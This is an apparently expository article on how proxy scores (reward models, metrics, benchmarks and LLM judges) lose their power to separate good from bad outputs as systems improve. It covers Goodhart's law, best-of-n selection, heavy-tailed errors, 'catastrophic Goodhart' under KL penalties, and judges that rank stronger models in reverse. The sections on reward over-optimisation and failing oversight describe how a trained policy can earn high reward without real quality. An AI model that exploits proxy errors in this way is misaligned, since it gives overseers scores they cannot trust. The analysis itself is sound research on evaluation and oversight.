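# Proxy targets that lose discriminative power as an optimised system improves

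## Fixed reference signals and their power to tell good from bad

Most machine-learning systems improve by training against a score. Engineers can seldom have an expert inspect every summary or medical answer a model writes, so they score the outputs with a cheaper substitute, such as a second model trained to imitate expert opinion, a file of correct answers or a standard test. Training the system to score higher works as long as higher scores go with better outputs. This tends to be true early on, when many outputs are bad and the bad ones are easy to spot, but it can stop being true once most outputs are good.

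For example, a school examiner might mark essays against a checklist that requires a stated thesis, evidence for it, paragraphs in a sensible order, and sound spelling. With this checklist, the examiner can identify failing essays almost without error. But the ten best essays in the county all satisfy every item, so their ranking depends on length, handwriting, or chance. The examiner is no worse than before, but the checklist doesn't measure the differences that remain between essays this good.

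The *ground truth* is the quality the school actually wants, whether or not anyone can measure it easily. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the ground truth, here the mark out of 100. The *reference signal* is the fixed thing that produces the mark, here the examiner's checklist, and it does so without any check against the essay's true quality.

In machine learning, the signal is often a reward model, which engineers train on people's preference judgements to score any output. A judge is a person or model whose verdicts are used directly as the score; developers often have one language model grade another's answers. Reference answers are stored outputs that someone has accepted as good, and the score measures how closely a new output matches them. A benchmark is a standard test with fixed questions and a marking rule, which developers mostly use to compare whole systems.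 The signal can also be a system's agreement with itself. The developer draws many answers to one question, treats the most frequent as correct and rewards the answers that match it, without using any outside information.

Apart from self-agreement, these signals have usually been based on or checked against real quality at some point. An exam board may have built the checklist by studying 200 essays that experienced teachers had ranked, and the checklist may reproduce that ranking very well. But no teacher reads essay 201. It gets the mark that an essay with its features would have deserved among the 200, and whether that mark is right depends on how closely essay 201 resembles them. For an arithmetic question with a single right answer, matching the answer key is the same as being right, but the score for an essay, a translation or a piece of advice can differ from its real quality.

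### Discriminative power, and three ways to lose it

Discriminative power is how reliably a proxy ranks two outputs as the ground truth would, at a given level of quality. The level matters, because one signal can be excellent among poor outputs and useless among good ones. For a working definition, let q be true quality, m(q) the average proxy score of outputs of that quality, and σ(q) the standard deviation of scores around the average. Then

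D(q) = m′(q) / σ(q),

the slope of the expected score divided by the noise in the score. Take two outputs whose true qualities are q and q + δ, with δ small. Their scores differ on average by about δ·m′(q), and if the noise is normal and independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ(q). The better output therefore scores higher with probability Φ(δ·D(q)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When D is zero this is one half, a coin toss.

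A signal can lose discriminative power because its slope falls to about zero (flat), stays positive but becomes small relative to the noise (noisy), or turns negative (reversed). The table gives invented average marks for essays of true quality 3, 4, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale. At the lower end, the noise is 4 marks in every row, and each signal ranks an essay of quality 4 above one of quality 3 about 98% of the time.

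| Form of failure | Mark at quality 3 | Mark at 4 | Mark at 8 | Mark at 9 | Noise at 8–9 | D at 8–9 | Chance that the 9 outscores the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 52 | 90 | 90 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Noisy | 40 | 52 | 88 | 90 | 10 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Reversed | 40 | 52 | 90 | 84 | 4 | −1.5 | 14% |

The flat row corresponds to the checklist with every box ticked. An examiner whose judgement of excellent essays changes with their mood would produce the noisy row, and one who mistakes an unusual structure for an error would produce the reversed row.

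Noisy, flat and reversed signals call for different remedies. Averaging k independent readings of each essay divides the noise by √k, so a noisy signal is still usable, though it takes a little over 80 readings of each essay to get the order right nine times in ten. Averaging doesn't help with a flat signal, and it makes a reversed one worse, since averaging four readings cuts the chance of the right order from 14% to about 2%. Readings by the same examiner are rarely independent, so averaging them usually reduces the noise by less than a factor of √k.

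If the school rewards high marks under the reversed signal, the essays get worse. Under the flat signal, the essays may keep improving without anyone being able to see it, or they may slowly get worse, since nothing in the marks would prevent it. A score that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence of whether true performance is improving or declining.

Because m(q) is an average over the outputs that currently occur at quality q, D depends on the outputs as well as on the signal. If pupils learn what is on the checklist, essays of quality 5 may start to earn 90, and the whole curve changes although the checklist stays the same.

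### How training and selection use the signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train against a reward model. People choose the output they prefer from each of many pairs, and engineers fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts the choice. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a probability distribution over outputs, then produces new outputs. The reward model scores them without further human judgments, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Unless the engineers collect new comparisons as the policy improves, the reward model's evidence comes only from outputs of the earlier, lower quality.

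For that reason engineers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy produces, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the new and starting policies. The result is in nats. For example, a policy that drops half of its former outputs, by probability, and keeps the relative proportions of the rest has moved ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the ground truth starts to fall, and researchers often plot it against this distance.

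Best-of-n needs no training. The user draws n outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the starting policy has a simple formula. Rank everything the model could produce by proxy score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw u is uniform. For the best of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of the logarithm of that density is ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] is −1/n,

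KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The distance grows slowly with n, and at the upper end ten times as many samples add about 2.3 nats. The formula is exact if the score depends only on the output and no two outputs tie. Otherwise it gives an upper bound.

A flat signal produces ties. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, and a checklist ranks essays perfectly up to the 90th percentile but gives full marks to everything above it. With a perfect signal, the best of 100 essays would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 would average 3.2. The checklist yields about 1.8 in both cases, because it chooses at random within the top tenth. The distance from the original distribution also stops growing, at ln 10, or 2.3 nats. In this example, choosing from 1,000 essays instead of 100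 takes more effort but neither raises nor lowers true quality.

### Goodhart, Campbell and four mechanisms

Economists and social scientists met the problem well before machine learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of it in 1975, writing on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the original version: an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, pointed out that the law applies even to genuine regularities, since these may depend heavily on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the data.

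Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, concerns people more directly. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant think it arguably has precedence over Goodhart's law. The slogan most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later than both. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024) credits the wording to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 critique of auditing in universities.

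These statements explain little about mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. They consider a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and who allows only states of the world where M exceeds some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is inexact. In the simplest model, the measure M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for high M selects for both high G and positive noise, so the winners' true quality is predictably lower than their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that only an exact measure avoids this. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four types of Goodhart effect. In their model, the slope is 1 and the noise is the same at every level of G, so D never falls. If G is also normally distributed, it keeps rising under selection, but more slowly than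 M.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes the system outside the range where anyone observed the relation between M and G. The analyst may have fitted too simple a curve, such as a straight line, because the higher-order terms were too small to notice in ordinary data. Or the relation itself may change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits, so measured speed no longer predicts damage as it did in ordinary weather.

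In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric M and the goal. Two school tests may correlate because general test-taking skill helps with both. If a teacher drills that skill, the remaining correlation comes from other factors and is probably weaker. A cruder example is a teacher who alters the grades, which changes M but not learning. The link can break even when the regulator understands every relationship correctly.

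Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, and Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category. In their model, the regulator's measure is M = G + X, where X is error. An agent who knows this favours cases in which its own goal and X are both high. Selecting on M favours high X, so the regulator picks the cases the agent wanted. They also include the supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

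These four are causes, whereas flat, noisy and reversed describe the resulting scores, and the two lists do not match one to one. A wind gauge that sticks at its maximum is flat and one whose reading drops as the wind rises is reversed, but both failures are extremal. An evaluator who sees only that the scores have stopped separating the best outputs cannot tell which cause is responsible.

### The pressure that selection creates

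John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that a single process, which they call proxy failure, underlies Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and many related phenomena in ecology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. They claim that rewarding an imperfect proxy, or selecting on it, always pushes it further from the goal.

The opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents delivered tails by the thousand, but rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some people began breeding rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

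The argument assumes that the proxy has consequences for those it measures, and that the system is complex enough for some ways of raising the proxy to do nothing for the goal. Actions then fall into three groups: those that serve only the goal, those that serve only the proxy, and those that serve both. The regulator hopes to encourage actions that serve both, but rewards any action that raises the proxy. Any search for easy ways to earn the reward will therefore eventually reach the actions that serve only the proxy, which in practice often take less effort.

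John and colleagues offer a conceptual synthesis with many illustrations. They acknowledge that the link between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like.

The process does not require deliberate cheating. Peacocks do not intend to mislead peahens, nor do training algorithms intend to mislead engineers. In AI, the proxy is typically a loss or objective function. Programmers write it because the algorithm needs some way to measure good performance, as the University of Bonn (2023) explained in an interview about the article.

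The psychologist Bruce Burns, in one of the twenty commentaries on John and colleagues, put more weight on motives. Burns observed that mental rules of thumb are also proxies but do not seem to decay with use, perhaps because no agent with opposed goals is working against them. Aligning agents' goals might therefore help where improving the proxy would not. John and colleagues agreed that shared goals help where they exist, but repeated elsewhere in their reply that agents can be passive recipients of selection, with machine learning as an example. That seems right for a reward model, since training can push a policy towards high-scoring mistakes even if the policy has no goal of its own.

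Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. John and colleagues chose the term "proxy failure" by analogy with "market failure", to mean a divergence between proxy and goal that is often only partial. A proxy can inflate without losing its information, as can happen when everyone's marks rise but their order stays roughly the same. Some proxies have such a direct causal link to the goal that nobody can fake them. A regulator may also be able to tolerate some noise.

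*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) represents the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle, and defines the proxy's information about the goal as the cosine of that angle. The cosine measures the effect on the goal when people pursue only the proxy. At 60 degrees it is 0.5, so their effort still does some good. At 90 degrees it is zero and the effort is wasted, and at 120 degrees it is −0.5 and the effort does damage. Competitors in the model also have some intrinsic wish to serve the goal, and in the simulations corruption levels off at a point that depends on the strength of that wish and on the proxy's information. A trained policy has no such wish unless training has instilled one, so its corruption may not level off in the same way.

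Jakob Kapeller and three co-authors, who study the sociology of science, raised a more basic objection in their commentary on John and colleagues. They argued that many proxies are bad from the start, with no feedback loop making them worse. For example, universities that want their research to benefit society count public appearances and citations in policy documents. Neither count shows whether the influence did any good, since harmful ideas can also reach many people, as eugenics did in the 1920s.

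In their reply, Braganza and colleagues made a concession by separating *open* proxy failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimisation, from *closed* proxy failure, where optimisation makes the proxy worse. John and colleagues had originally meant only the closed kind. The difference matters in practice because relying more heavily on the proxy may still help in an open failure but tends to make things worse in a closed one.

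A frozen reward model's scoring rule cannot deteriorate, and any errors in it were there before training began. Training changes which outputs the model has to score, and makes those with scores that are too high more common. Whether more optimisation still helps therefore depends on the sign and size of D at the policy's current quality, and accuracy measured on the policy's initial outputs may be a poor guide to that.

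## Why the correlation falls among the best candidates

A proxy can rank the best candidates badly even if nobody games it and its errors are no larger at the top than elsewhere. The best candidates are often close in true quality, so an error that is small compared with the differences across the whole field can be large compared with the differences among them.

Suppose the true quality of all the essays in a county has a standard deviation of 10 marks, and an examiner's random errors have a standard deviation of 4.8. The marks then correlate with true quality at 0.9. Now suppose the same examiner marks essays by scholarship finalists, and the true quality of these essays has a standard deviation of only 2 marks. The errors now vary more than twice as much as the true quality, so the correlation falls to 0.38.

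Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation in the full field, and u the ratio of the narrowed spread of true quality to the full spread. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, the squared correlation is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality. With true quality at unit variance in the full field, the error has variance (1 − r²)/r². In the narrowed group true quality has variance u² and the error is as before, so r′² = u²/(u² + (1 − r²)/r²), which rearranges to

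r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The table starts from r = 0.9. Its last column assumes bell curves throughout and takes two candidates at random from the group.

| Spread left (u) | Correlation (r′) | Chance that the better of two scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |

D, the slope of the expected score divided by the noise, is the same in every row. The examiner separates two essays 5 marks apart as well as ever, but few finalists are that far apart. Ten equally bad essays would be just as hard to rank as ten equally good ones. Being at the top doesn't by itself narrow a field very much, since the best tenth of a bell curve still has 41% of the full spread, which leaves a correlation of 0.65.

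Range restriction alone cannot turn a positive correlation negative, because r′ always has the same sign as r. A small group can still show a negative correlation by chance. A random sample of four candidates will show one about 26% of the time if the population correlation is 0.38, and about 37% of the time if it is 0.20.

### The test in machine translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which people rate the output of translation systems. It also runs a contest between metrics, the automatic scores that developers use in place of those ratings. Many metrics compare a system's output with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU, the best known, counts the short word sequences the two share.

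*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) covered 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs. For English to German, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 0.969 over all 22 systems. When Ma and colleagues dropped the worst systems step by step, the correlation was below 0.5 for the best 10 and negative for the best 6 and the best 4. The baseline metrics showed an obvious downward trend in seven language pairs, and most of the newer metrics showed the same trend. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

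Keeping only the top few systems leaves a group that is better, closer together in quality and smaller. To separate these effects, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, kept the number of systems fixed. They sorted the systems by human rating and moved a window of four or eight from the bottom of the list to the top. If metrics were worse at judging good systems, the correlation should have fallen as the window moved up.

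In windows of four systems, the correlation mostly fluctuated. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was +1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system. Windows of eight gave steadier figures but no consistent trend with quality. Comparing language pairs showed no consistent trend either. In four pairs, the best systems were close to human translators. As weaker systems were excluded, the correlation fell in two of these pairs, held steady in one and rose in English to Chinese. It also fell in English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

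Outliers also inflated the high correlations over all systems. Two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest, and almost any metric ranks a very bad system low. Without those two, BLEU's correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.81. The range-restriction formula gives the same fall if removing them cuts the spread of true quality to about 35% of its original value. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that uses no reference translation, falls from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all of it came from the outliers.

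This evidence suggests that the correlation drops in small groups of systems of similar quality, whether they are good or bad. It may still drop further among the best systems, because most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems, which Mathur and colleagues considered too few to settle the matter. They also cite work by Fomicheva and Specia that found the opposite for single sentences, where metrics were better at distinguishing among good translations than among bad ones.

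This gives developers little reassurance, because when they decide whether a small change has improved a system, they are nearly always comparing two systems of similar quality, however good those systems are.

Summarisation researchers had much the same argument. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the available human ratings came from older, weaker systems. Metrics that agreed on those summaries disagreed strongly on high-scoring ones, and there were no human ratings to show which metrics were right. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) revisited the experiments in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* and found that metrics disagree within any narrow range of scores.

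In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) calculated the correlation between automatic scores and human judgement using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small margins common in practice. For ROUGE, a word-overlap score similar to BLEU, their best estimate of the correlation was near zero.

Metrics have improved since. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual segments. A strong correlation over whole systems still depends on how widely the systems differ in quality, so figures from different years are hard to compare.

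Some systems in the same year's translation contest produced many translations and kept the one rated highest by a quality-estimation model, which scores translations without a reference. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems, and the human ranking later replaced it. Selecting translations with a proxy affects the scores in a way that a narrow field alone does not.

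### Selecting on the score

In the regressional Goodhart effect, selection favours lucky errors along with real quality. The size of this effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose true quality T has mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is S = T + E, where the error E is normal, independent of T and has variance σ². Then the correlation r between S and T satisfies r² = 1/(1 + σ²).

Suppose T is also normal, and a candidate scores s. The probability density of true quality t is proportional to

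exp(−t²/2) · exp(−(s − t)²/(2σ²)).

The first factor is how common quality t is, and the second is how likely an error of s − t is. The product is another bell curve, and its peak lies where t = (s − t)/σ². Solving for t gives

E[T | S = s] = s/(1 + σ²) = r²s.

A candidate who scores 3 has an expected true quality of 2.43 when r = 0.9, but only 0.75 when r = 0.5. The next table applies the result to best-of-n.

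| n | Winner's score, r = 0.9 | Winner's true quality, r = 0.9 | Winner's score, r = 0.5 | Winner's true quality, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

True quality keeps rising with n, but with the weaker proxy most of the winner's score is luck. The correlation between score and true quality also falls among the selected candidates. The range-restriction formula applies again, with u now the narrowed spread of the scores. For r = 0.9, it gives a correlation of 0.65 in the top tenth by score, 0.54 in the top hundredth and 0.47 in the top thousandth.

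In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the disappointment that a decision maker should expect after choosing the option with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their simulations.

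Their Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, which in the model above means multiplying the score by r². This gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's quality. It can improve the choice of winner only if some scores are noisier than others, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

### Errors with heavy tails

So far the errors have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Other distributions can make them more common. Suppose half of all candidates are mediocre, with true quality 0, and half are good, with true quality 1. A candidate who scores s is either good with an error of s − 1 or mediocre with an error of s. If f is the probability density of the error, the chance that the candidate is good is f(s − 1)/(f(s − 1) + f(s)).

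| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, density proportional to e^−\|x\| | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/x⁴ for x above 1 | 94% | 71% | 60% | 51% |

When errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is close to proof of quality. When they follow a power law, an error of 100 is barely rarer than an error of 99. A score of 100 then almost certainly includes a huge error, which both good and mediocre candidates can have.

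A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are an example. D doesn't reflect whether the noise is heavy-tailed, because it depends on the noise only through its standard deviation.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version for errors that are independent of true quality, which has an upper limit. As n grows, the true quality of the best-of-n winner approaches that limit under normal errors and levels off below it under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of an unselected output. The strength of the correlation affects only how large n must be before the decline occurs, not whether it occurs.

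Their simulations used up to 512 candidates and drew errors from Student's t, a family of bell-shaped distributions whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. At 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, true quality peaked and then fell at all six correlations they tried. At 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies an eventual fall, so a rise throughout the tested range does not rule out a fall with more candidates.

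El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same sum of goal and independent error, but measured the correlation between score and goal within the top fraction α of candidates by score. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation tends to zero extremely slowly as α shrinks. If the goal is bounded and the error is exponentially distributed, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some α, and further selection leaves the expected goal value unchanged.

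When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top candidates. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, and under a power law the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. The poor candidates who pass therefore tend to score higher than the good ones who pass. In the worst cases the correlation is about −0.5. As selection tightens further, the correlation rises back towards zero and the expected goal value falls to its average across all candidates.

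For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/r² − 1). At a correlation of r = 0.9, that means selecting at least the top 49%, and selecting only the top 1% would require r = 0.99995. The rule can be far too strict when the goal also follows a power law. If the goal's tail is lighter than the error's, the harm begins only at much smaller fractions, and if it is heavier, the correlation rises towards 1 as selection tightens.

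### Catastrophic Goodhart and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the usual safeguard against errors in the reward is the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty works, modelling the proxy reward as true utility plus error.

If the starting policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, another policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. It does this by adding a small amount to the probability of outputs with rewards above some threshold. For example, if the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, one output in a billion exceeds 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. With a threshold of a million and a probability of 1 in 100,000, the same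 gain requires only 0.0003 nats.

If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, a policy that stays close to the starting policy cannot gain much true utility. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a policy that gets very high reward but has no more utility than the starting policy. The argument so far does not assume that error and utility are independent. The theorems prove only that such policies exist, and whether training produces one depends on the training dynamics.

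If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without bound as engineers relax the KL penalty. The tails matter in the same way without a KL penalty, when one accepts all outputs above a threshold and raises the threshold. If error is independent of utility, the expected utility of the accepted outputs falls back to the overall average when error has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility, and grows without limit when error has a sufficiently light tail.

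Best-of-n cannot exploit rare outputs so easily, since it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n. This holds for rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, a condition that includes many heavy tails but excludes power laws. The bound limits only the proxy reward, so true quality can still fall back to the average, as Gui and colleagues describe.

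### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results for light tails rest on independence, which is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility is normal with standard deviation 1. Outputs with utility between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of utility and has light tails. Yet about one output in a thousand scores above 6 through error, and only one in a billion deserves to. The highest scores come almost entirely from the middling band, so strict selection cannot push expected utility past 1. (They give the limit as 0, but normal errors still favour the top of the band, so the limit is 1. Their point stands.)

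Gui and colleagues showed that when the noise is greatest for poor outputs, even normally distributed errors can make the best-of-n winner worse than a random choice. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens.

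Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's rewards for random strings of tokens. Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-reward strings found only modest rewards, on extremely improbable text. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by roughly 0.02. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but they do not show whether the errors depend on quality.

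Gui and colleagues tested that dependence more directly, using answers whose correctness a program can check. They took 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, and asked whether the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average. They were in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and the six exceptions were all in code generation. In that task, picking the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues had found light tails in a Starling model of the same size, so dependence between error and quality is a more likely cause than heavy tails.

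The spread of the top scores can be computed without knowing which answers are correct, but it did not help predict where a cap on n would improve results. The correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted this very well, as did accuracy at ranking pairs across the whole range. In these data, most of the reward models that ranked poorly at the top also ranked poorly across the whole range.

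## When the system becomes better than its judge

Selection does the most damage when a score's errors depend on quality. Such errors arise when a judge marks other systems' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge marks a right answer wrong if its own answer is mistaken, and marks a wrong answer right if it made the same mistake.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can rank systems better than itself in exactly the wrong order. It also proves a limit on how much a small number of expert labels can correct the judge's scores.

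### Scoring by agreement

Suppose every question has a yes or no answer, and the judge gets a fraction *a* of them right. A system's score is the fraction of questions on which it agrees with the judge. Suppose also that each system is right on every question the judge gets right, and on some others.

Take a system with true accuracy b. It and the judge are both right on a fraction a of the questions, and there they agree. On a further b − a the system is right and the judge is wrong, so they disagree. On the remaining 1 − b both are wrong, and since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, they agree again. The system's score is therefore

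a + (1 − b) = 1 + a − b.

Each percentage point of true accuracy that the system gains lowers its score by a point. With a judge that is 80% accurate, systems that are 85, 90 and 95% accurate score 95, 90 and 85%. A perfect system scores 80%, and a copy of the judge scores 100%. Every answer the judge marks wrong is actually right, and the judge marks all of the system's real mistakes as right.

The same judge can rank weaker systems perfectly. If a system is right only where the judge is right, its score is 1 − a + b, which rises with b. The score rises until the system matches the judge, then falls as the system improves further. An engineer who had tested the judge only on weaker systems would not have seen the fall.

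Now suppose instead that the system's errors are independent of the judge's. They are both right on ab of the questions and both wrong on (1 − a)(1 − b), so the score is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − a) + b(2a − 1).

This rises with b for any judge that is right more than half the time. The three systems now score 71, 74 and 77%. The order is right, but the gaps shrink from 5 points to 3 and the scores are noisier. If each system answers its own random sample of questions, separating the 85% system from the 90% one takes about five times as many questions as it would with a perfect answer key.

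Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They simulated a judge that gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, and its scores left the ranking of real models almost intact. They also used GPT-4, which is 84% accurate on MMLU, to score Claude Sonnet and a set of fictitious models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Although GPT-4 was the more accurate judge, its scores illustrated the reversal.

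Suppose one system corrects some of another's mistakes and adds none of its own. It gains a point of agreement for each corrected mistake that the judge does not make and loses a point for each one that the judge also makes. If the corrected mistakes are a fraction δ of all questions, and the judge shares a proportion s of them, the score changes by δ(1 − 2s). The better system therefore scores higher only if the judge shares fewer than half of the corrected mistakes. The judge shares all of them in the reversed example and 20% of them when errors are independent.

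Real models lie somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. On yes/no questions the agreement score is a + b − 1 plus twice this quantity. The table applies it to the 80% judge.

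| True accuracy | Score, independent errors | Score, ρ = 0.4 | Score, system right wherever the judge is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71% | 82.4% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 83.6% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 84.0% | 85% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the score still ranks systems correctly, but a ten-point difference in true accuracy changes the score by only about a point and a half. The correlations in the last column are 0.84, 0.67 and 0.46, each the highest possible for a judge and system with those accuracies.

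When a question has more than two options, a system that corrects an answer the judge also got wrong loses a point only if both had picked the same wrong option. Reversal is therefore milder on multiple-choice tests, unless models tend to favour the same wrong options.

### How alike models' errors are

Dorner and colleagues based their assumption on Mania and Sra's observation that when one image or text classifier beats another on real data, it is mostly right wherever the weaker one is right. Language models fit this pattern less closely. When Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard from July 2024, the resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

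Measured correlations are often near the 0.4 in the table. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that the errors of 15 models had a mean correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.25, for the written verdicts of 15 open-weight models on true and false claims.

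The errors of better models also seem to be more alike. A raw count of shared verdicts would not show this, because two accurate models agree often by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

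(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one case, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

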